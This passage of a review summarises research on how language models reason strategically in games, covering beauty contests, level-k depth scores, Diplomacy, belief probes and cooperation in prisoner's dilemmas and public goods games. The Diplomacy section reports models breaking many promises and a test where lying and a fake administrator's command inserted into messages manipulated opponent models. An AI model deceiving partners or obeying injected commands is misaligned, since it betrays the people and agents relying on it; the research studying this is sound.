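When the target is four-thirds of the average, the guesses should climb from 50 to 67, 89 and finally 100. Five of the six models showed no strategic reasoning in this version. Lee and Kader suspect the models learned from a literature in which guesses nearly always go down. This version is also hard for people, and o1-preview did about as well as people did.

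In a preliminary check, the researchers told each model what all the other players had chosen and asked for the best reply. In the basic game, GPT-3.5 got this right 8% of the time, mostly because it answered with the plain average. The other five models answered correctly, including Claude Instant, whose guesses in the real game were no better than random. Claude Instant could do the arithmetic when given the other players' numbers, but it did not work out those numbers itself.

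The claim that o1-preview did "better than people" needs qualification, because Lee and Kader scored how deep its guesses were and did not enter them in a contest against people, where a guess several steps below everyone else's would lose. The prompt gave the rules and the number of players but did not describe the opponents, so a low guess may reflect an assumption that they are clever. The two-player version requires no prediction, because the lower number always wins and 0 can never lose. o1-preview played that version almost perfectly, which shows that it had worked through the rules.

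Feedback helped the stronger models. Over ten rounds in which they were told the previous averages, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview all moved their guesses close to 0, about as quickly as human players did, while GPT-3.5 stayed near 50. Following a trend in past numbers is easier than predicting the first round. The models ranked roughly the same in the first round as in the one-off game.

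### Depth scores in thirteen games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, extended the same idea to 22 models and 13 one-off games, each played 30 times. The set includes zero-sum games, games that reward cooperation, games with a temptation to cheat, and games in which one player has to infer what type of opponent it faces. Their method also estimates τ, but it allows for mistakes. A player at level $k$ chooses option $a$ with probability

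$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda_k U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda_k U(b)}}$$

where $U(a)$ is the payoff the player expects from the option and $\lambda_k$ is its sensitivity to payoffs, which grows with $k$. At zero sensitivity the player chooses at random, and at very high sensitivity it always takes the best option. The researchers fitted τ and the sensitivity separately for each game, so that a confusing game would not make a model look shallow.

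Reasoning models came out ahead. o3-mini had the highest depth, alone or tied, in seven of the games and DeepSeek-R1 in five, while o1-preview was the sole leader in four. No model led everywhere, as a selection from the scores makes clear:

| Estimated steps (τ), basic version of each game | Zero-sum | Cooperation | Mixed motives | Sequential | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 3.59 |
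| o1-preview | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 3.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 3.08 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 | 2.83 |

The two DeepSeek models give the fairest comparison of the effect of reasoning training, since R1 is a reasoning model built from V3. R1's depth was greater than V3's in ten of the 13 games and smaller in three. In the basic zero-sum game, both models still played almost at random.

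IBM's Granite 3.1 MoE, a very small model, beat every other model in the basic mixed-motive game. Jia and colleagues take results like this as evidence that size alone does not determine strategic reasoning. But Granite may have scored well without reasoning deeply. The method infers depth from how often a model picks the option that a deep reasoner would pick, so a model that picks that option out of habit gets the same score. The method can also underrate a strong model. Mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, where a model inclined to cooperate will score low however well it understands the game, and this may be why o1-preview scored 0.14. The measure also has a ceiling. In one game about an opponent's hidden type, six models tied at 4.225, including a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

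Telling models to think step by step did not reliably raise their scores. Jia and colleagues repeated the games with this instruction, mainly for models without built-in reasoning. Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic zero-sum game but fell from 4.23 to 0.56 in a game about the opponent's type. GPT-4o did the opposite, falling from 1.54 to 0.51 in the first game and rising from 1.95 to 3.07 in the second. Models with low scores were the most likely to gain. This experiment tested an instruction in the prompt, so it does not contradict the chess results, in which models trained to reason played better when they were allowed to reason for longer.

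Irrelevant details in the prompt also changed the scores. GPT-4o reasoned more deeply when given a female persona than a male one. In the only game with human data, 17 of the model configurations scored above people, who ranked in the middle. One game with 30 plays per model is weak evidence for how models compare with humans in general.

### Hidden cards and secret roles

Depth scores come from isolated choices. Games with many turns also test whether a player can learn about its opponents from their actions. An early baseline is GTBench, a collection of game-theoretic tasks that Duan and colleagues published in 2024 in a paper whose subtitle refers to the "strategic reasoning limitations" of language models. On GameBench, a similar collection from the same year, no model matched human players, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. These results are for chat models from before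 o1.

The need to predict opponents is easy to quantify in poker. If the pot holds 100 chips and an opponent makes a final bet of 50, a player must pay 50 for the chance to win 150. Calling is profitable if the player holds the better hand more than a quarter of the time. That depends on the player's own cards and on how often this opponent bets with a weak hand, which the player can estimate only from earlier bets. In Werewolf, the hidden information is which few players belong to the werewolf side. The group votes on whom to expel, and the werewolves try to persuade the others that they are innocent.

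Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in early 2026. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in both games, as well as in chess, although Flash is Google's cheaper model. A place in a ranking doesn't show how large the lead was or whether a good human player would have won. The ranking also predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6, so by late 2026 it describes an earlier generation.

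### Diplomacy, with and without a planning engine

In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for supply centres, which support armies and fleets. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's, and allies are free to break their promises. To play well, players must therefore predict who will keep their word each turn.

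*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The harness describes the board in text, lists every legal order, and shows the nearest enemy units and unclaimed supply centres for each of the model's units. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. If a model fails to answer within 30 seconds or sends an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, it orders the unit to stay where it is.

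To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score is

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + B$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the last year in which the model was still alive, $C$ is its number of supply centres at that point, and $B$ is a bonus of one point for each year by which it won early. Counting years from 1900, a model that survives to the end with 12 centres scores 37.

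| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The larger models generally did better, but the top six models' margins of error overlap. The table is weak evidence about generations, because all 12 models came out within about eight months of each other in 2024 and 2025. Only one model clearly succeeds another in the table. Llama 4 Maverick followed Llama 3.3, and their scores differ by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. The table also doesn't show the sharp division between reasoning and non-reasoning models seen in chess. Kimi K2, which answers without reasoning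 at length first, finished within a point of o3.

A second experiment suggests why. When Duffy and colleagues removed the negotiations and kept only the orders, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. With negotiations, the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers hypothesize that o3 kept friendlier relations with its neighbours and was then reluctant to take their territory. If so, o3 was the better tactician, but its diplomacy lowered its score.

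Rule-following and prompting also strongly affected the results. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The prompts for the main comparison were deliberately plain. When the researchers emphatically told Devstral Small to attack instead of holding its position, its record as France rose from three wins in ten games to nine. The instruction corrected the model's excessive passivity but did not make it any better at reading its opponents.

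Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify promises in the messages and judge whether the next orders kept them. The four models they examined broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A player who knew these rates could predict its allies much better than one who believed every message. However, some of the broken promises were probably failed attempts to keep them, because the models often got support orders wrong and GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a breach.

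The opponents were easy to manipulate. In a separate test, the researchers had a model play Turkey and told it to win over the hostile powers around it, which Mistral Small played. Lying worked 11% of the time, and inserting a fake administrator's command in the message worked 31%. Success against players like these is poor evidence of how a model would do against experienced people.

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, far better than general language models did in 2025, but its results are not comparable with theirs. Cicero joined a language model of only 2.7 billion parameters to a separate planning engine. The engine predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model negotiated based on that plan. Meta had also trained the system on games between people. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found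 that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and less through its communication. Because Cicero was a specialised program for one game, its success is weak evidence of what a general model can do when it has to make the predictions itself.

### From observation to belief to action

A lost game doesn't show whether the player misread the opponent or read them correctly but chose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate the two by looking inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers used repeated matrix games, a simple form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff.

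As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and its next word depends on them. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model chose an action. They then trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to use them to predict a hidden fact, such as the opponent's card. If the probe succeeds on new games, the model must contain the information in an accessible form. The researchers call this information the model's internal belief, without claiming that it resembles a human belief. They also asked the model about the same fact in words.

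#### Between observation and belief

The model's internal beliefs were more accurate than its stated answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder probe. To check whether the probes were inferring the facts themselves, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw history and payoffs. The formula did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each option, which takes little more than counting. It was no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model itself had done some of the inference for those two.

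The beliefs became less accurate when the inference needed several steps. In the easiest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, one that plays option A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63%. The model had to match the history to one of them, and the larger models' internal beliefs were right more than 75% of the time. When the opponent's habits also depended on whether the round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the model had to work out each type's strategy from a table of payoffs.

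The models' beliefs also stopped keeping up with the evidence as games went on. With the two types above, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Starting from even odds, one A makes the second type 69% likely, and three in a row make it 92% likely. Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' changes in belief with the correct changes in each round. The early changes were about the right size, but by the tenth round of the matrix games the models were reacting too weakly to new moves, and the correlation between actual and correct changes had dropped to less than half its starting value. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the model's internal numbers, and the middle moves were the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start, cheating in the middle and behaving well again before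 an important decision.

#### Between belief and action

For the matrix games, the researchers calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best reply to its own internal belief. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games, but that figure counts even tiny gains, so the size of the gain is more informative. Llama's actual play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement from random choice to perfect play. Acting on its internal belief would have achieved 96.2% of the rest, for a total of about 97.5%. On these figures, almost all of Llama's shortfall came from its choice of action and very little from a wrong prediction.

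Poor prediction can't explain all of that shortfall. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one option is better whatever the opponent does. Some bad choices came from the options' labels. When the best option was called A, the model often chose it with a probability above 90%, but the probability was much lower when it was called B. Swapping the order of the options made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter itself.

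The researchers then altered the internal numbers directly to push them towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, the model's actions moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In poker, the effect for gpt-oss was no better than chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' actions far more but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

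Llama also made good choices when its beliefs about its opponent were less accurate. In a version where the prompt always included the payoffs, it chose the best reply 94% of the time in the condition where its belief about the opponent's type was least accurate. It may have based its choice directly on the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, without identifying the opponent's type. A high score in a game therefore doesn't prove that the model has understood its opponent.

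An important limit of these findings is that the prompts told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they had no room to write out a prediction and work from it. This is closer to how GPT-4o answers than to how a reasoning model does. The researchers repeated the parts of the study that need no access to a model's internals with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could both write out their reasoning first, and with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly. The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all cases. They did better in the red and blue rounds than in the simple version, reacted to new evidence for longer, and had mostly lost the preference for a letter. Before choosing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out what it expected the opponent to do. This may also partly explain why reasoning models did well in the experiments of Lee and Kader and of Jia and colleagues.

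The evidence on newer models' actions is narrower, because the researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. When each player had two options, choosing the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised the model's payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three options, that share rose to 28.1%.

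## Cooperation and defection across model versions

A player who predicts an opponent correctly still has to decide whether to cooperate, so its score can change with its willingness to cooperate even if its skill stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, players earn 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Over ten rounds, two steady cooperators earn 30 points each and two steady defectors earn 10 each. A player who defects only in the last round against a steady cooperator earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and the cooperator earns 27.

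Those 2 extra points lead to an argument called backward induction. No rounds follow round ten, so defecting there scores more whatever the other player does. Two players who see this will both defect in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so the same reasoning applies to round nine, then to round eight, and so on back to the start. Both players end up with 10 points instead of 30.

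Each step assumes that the other player is following the same argument. If the other player isn't, defecting from the start can lead to a much lower score than cooperating. The table includes tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

| Player's total over ten rounds | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
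|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Cooperates nine times, then defects | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Suppose a developer's old model always cooperates and its new one always defects. Against opponents that always cooperate, the score rises from 30 to 50, but against tit-for-tat it falls from 30 to 14. The new model therefore looks like a better or worse strategist depending on the opponent, even though it may understand the game as well as the old one did.

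### An unforgiving GPT-4

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 different two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The models answered with a single letter and had no room to reason. The 2025 journal version added Claude 2, Llama 2 and human opponents. A model's score was its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. In games of the prisoner's dilemma type, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 0.807, its successor text-davinci-003 0.841 and GPT-4 0.871.

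This apparently steady progress is on a measure that favours defection. In the version that the researchers studied most closely, mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points, mutual defection earns each 5, and defecting against a cooperator earns 10. A model that cooperates in every round with a partner that does the same scores only 0.8, and it can get a perfect score only by defecting against a cooperator in every round.

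Akata and colleagues say GPT-4 did well because it was "particularly unforgiving and selfish". When an opponent defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It earned 90 points from round two onwards, whereas forgiving at once would have earned 72. The researchers acknowledge that defecting can be the best choice when the number of rounds is known. GPT-4 was able to forgive when prompted differently. After the researchers added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three.

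The same inflexibility lowered GPT-4's own score in Battle of the Sexes, where two players choose between two events and score nothing unless they pick the same one. Each player gets 10 points at their favourite event and 7 at the other's. Against an opponent that alternated between the events, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time and GPT-4 scored about 50 points over ten rounds. It would have scored 85 by alternating in step with its opponent. GPT-4 could predict the pattern from round five onwards, and Akata and colleagues found that it coordinated better when they asked it for a prediction before each choice.

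### Tournaments with an uncertain ending

Backward induction needs a known last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, removed it by ending matches at random. After each round, the match stopped with a probability $p$ that the prompt stated, so an average match lasted about $1/p$ rounds. Whether cooperation pays then depends on $p$. Against grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects for good, the expected totals are

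$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{3}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{always defect: } 5 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

When $p$ is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 25%, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8. The two earn the same at 50%, and at 75% defecting earns more, with 5.3 points to 4.

Each main tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies. Every player played every other player in each of five phases. Between phases, each strategy's number of copies changed with the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy scoring 10% above average gained about 21% in copies. The models were instructed to maximise their total score.

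| Share of moves that were cooperative | OpenAI model | Google model |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash), $p$ = 10% | 80.9% | 63.1% |
| Older models, $p$ = 25% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Newer models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash), $p$ = 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Newer models, $p$ = 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| Newer models, $p$ = 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Both companies' newer models cooperated more than the older ones in long matches, where cooperating scores more points against players who retaliate. Against a strategy that repeats successful moves and changes unsuccessful ones, Google's average score rose from 29.3 to 37.7 points per match as its cooperation rate rose from 61% to 79%. The exact gain is uncertain because match lengths were random.

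The newer models differed sharply when $p$ was 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. Yet their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini's average probably includes the later phases, when GPT-4o mini was gone and nearly every remaining player was defecting and earning 1 point.

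Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to its circumstances and GPT-4o mini doesn't. Gemini's results fit the arithmetic above well. GPT-4o mini showed poor judgment in cooperating, since it was told to maximise points, but it probably did not become more generous at 75%, though they suggest it did. About three quarters of all moves in such short matches are opening moves, made before there is anything to retaliate against. The comparison is also limited because each tournament ran only once and Gemini 2.5 Flash, unlike GPT-4o mini, can reason before it answers.

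### Twenty-five models in one study

The widest comparison is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. Its cooperation score combines results from ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten, and labelled the options with neutral letters.

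Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso reports "generational drift" in opposite directions, with cooperation falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. These are the results for the three largest groups of models:

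| Model | Opponents | Cooperation overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
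| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed strategies | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Models and fixed strategies | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
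| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed strategies | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | Models and fixed strategies | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
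| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the most unusual of the other developers' models because it cooperated more often after an opponent defected (22.2%) than after one cooperated (14.3%). An opponent that defects against it therefore gains in that round and also makes it more likely to cooperate in the next.

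#### Does cooperation drift across generations?

The models in the OpenAI series from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano differ in size as well as generation. Size alone may matter, since GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano belong to the same generation but their cooperation rates differ by 23 percentage points. Among the Mini models, cooperation falls from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. This is an eightfold drop, compared with the 33-fold drop Affonso reports for the whole series. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but the paper's figures show defection rising from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double.

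Against the same kinds of opponents, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 62.9% of the time after an opponent cooperated, while GPT-5 Mini did so 10.5% of the time. Reasoning may account for part of the drop, because the GPT-5 models can reason before answering, and the study lists them as non-reasoning models without giving an effort setting.

Cooperation among OpenAI's larger models fell from 53.7% in GPT-4.1 to 23.0% in GPT-5.3, then recovered to 48.4% in GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals for GPT-4.1 (45.2% to 62.2%) and GPT-5.4 (39.8% to 57.0%) overlap widely. At Google, cooperation rose steadily across the three generations of Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Cooperation barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. A new version can therefore cooperate much more or much less than the last, and these results do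 not support projecting any company's trend forward.

Differences in the tests also complicate comparisons between small and large models. The 16 mostly small models played one another as well as fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing in each game. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents cooperated in 50% of the rounds that preceded its choices, and Claude Opus 4.6's in 72%. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents but kept its own responses, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37% to 51%, compared with 68% for Opus. More cooperative opponents could therefore explain nearly half of the gap. Opus prompted some of that cooperation by cooperating itself, because tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.

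Measured cooperation can depend more on the test than on the model's generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85.2% of its moves in the 10% tournament of Payne and Alloui-Cros but on only 28.5% in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini's figures were 87.6% and 50.3%. The tests differed in their opponents, their mix of games and whether the models knew when the game would end.

#### The last round

In games with a known ending, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. The models' rates ranged from zero to well above that:

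| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
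| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the 32-point strategy from the start of this section. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, which is consistent with full backward induction but would score only about 14 points against tit-for-tat.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, because their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates in the tenth and last round scores at least one point less than it would by defecting. The share of last rounds with cooperation rose from 32% for Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6. Judged by its own points, the newer model therefore plays the last round worse, but a change in disposition would explain this equally as well as a loss of skill.

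#### Does strategic depth converge?

Affonso's other main claim is that the models converge on strategic depth. Their depth scores range from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11. The published cooperation rates give a coefficient of about 0.5, so the models do differ much more in cooperation than in depth. The paper's headline figure, a 48-fold divergence in cooperation, exaggerates the contrast because it divides by GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5%. The same two models' defection rates differ by a factor of 3.5.

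A single set of scores can't show convergence, which would require the gaps between models to shrink over time. The highest score is two thirds above the lowest. Turning on reasoning also raised depth in all three pairs of models that Affonso compared, which fits the level-k results and suggests that the models haven't reached a common limit.

The paper's answer key also seems to be wrong for one of the five depth games, where it gives $15 each as the equilibrium. Each player asks for between $11 and $20, and both receive their requests if the total is $20 or less. Otherwise only the lower request is paid, and equal requests split the money. Two requests of at least $11 always total more than $20, so a player always gains by undercutting the other until both ask for $11.

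### Reasoning and public goods

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps an endowment or puts it in a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. Each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the giver always loses half a point. But if all four contribute, each ends up with twice as much as if nobody does.

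Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The rate fell by about 60% with five or six reasoning steps, and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. However, the content of the steps, which GPT-4o wrote itself, may have pushed it toward contributing less. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

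Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, again with 100 trials for each game:

| Cooperative choices out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

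Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again the cleanest comparison, lost only a few points. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. In Affonso's repeated games, reasoning had almost no effect. It changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by half a point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). One likely explanation is that reasoning leads a model to defect in a one-shot game, where defection always gives the higher payoff, while repetition gives a reasoning model a reason to cooperate.

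Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, did use a repeated game and still found reasoning models free-riding, or taking a share of the pot while contributing little. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round every player first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. With all seven in one group, player $i$ earned

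$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6 \times (c_1 + \dots + c_7)}{7}$$

where $c_i$ is that player's contribution. A contributed token thus returns only about 0.23 tokens to the giver. A further 20 tokens could pay for sanctions: a reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. Including those tokens, full cooperation without punishment pays 52 per round and universal free-riding pays 40.

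| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
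| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The evidence against reasoning is strongest for o1-mini, whose contributions eventually fell to zero. o3-mini doesn't fit the pattern, because its average contribution rose with reasoning effort while its payoff fell. Under the payoff formula, an average contribution of 12.6 tokens should give a payoff of about 47.5 before sanctions, but the high-effort players received 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must account for the missing 10.6 tokens. There was only one run at that setting, so the result may have been bad luck.

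### Better play or worse judgment

These results could mean that reasoning models have become better players, because they take into account that contributing loses them points and that they will benefit from other players' contributions anyway. Both research teams favour the interpretation that the models have worse judgment, because they give up a profitable partnership for a small immediate gain.

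Comparing payoffs within a group can't show which of these readings is correct. In the ten-round example, a constant defector beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9, although it could have earned 32 by defecting only in the last round. A player's strategy should instead be judged against what a different strategy would have earned in the same seat with the same partners. Li and Shirado found that o1 out-earned GPT-4o within mixed groups over ten rounds, but this is a within-group comparison like the 14–9 result. It would be more useful to compare o1's earnings alongside three GPT-4o players with the 3,932 points that GPT-4o averages in that seat when all four players are GPT-4o. Li and Shirado conclude that the decline in cooperation eventually lowers individual earnings too. However, o1 had limited information to plan with, because the prompt described future interactions only as uncertain.

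Payoffs in groups of identical models measure how well everyone does if they all rely on the same model. By that measure, the reasoning models clearly did worse. Groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points, less than a fifth of the GPT-4o groups' total, and in the sanctions game o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o. But a single free-rider among six GPT-4o players would earn about 59 tokens per round if the others kept contributing as before. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, so free-riding might well have been the better choice for that player.

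The instructions also affect what these results show about skill. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, so o1-mini's free-riding partly reflects which goal it adopted. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so GPT-5 Nano's constant defection could reflect either its goal or poor strategy. As with the seller in the earlier bargaining example, telling the model to earn as many points as possible would help distinguish the two. If it still always defected against tit-for-tat, it would give up 18 of the 32 points available over ten rounds.

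## Negotiation results from early chat models to reasoning models

In a negotiation, each side usually knows its own limit and has to infer the other side's from offers and messages. A model can get a poor result because it misreads the other side, tends to concede, or writes down a different deal from the one it agreed to. Researchers use several measures to tell these causes apart.

### Measuring a deal

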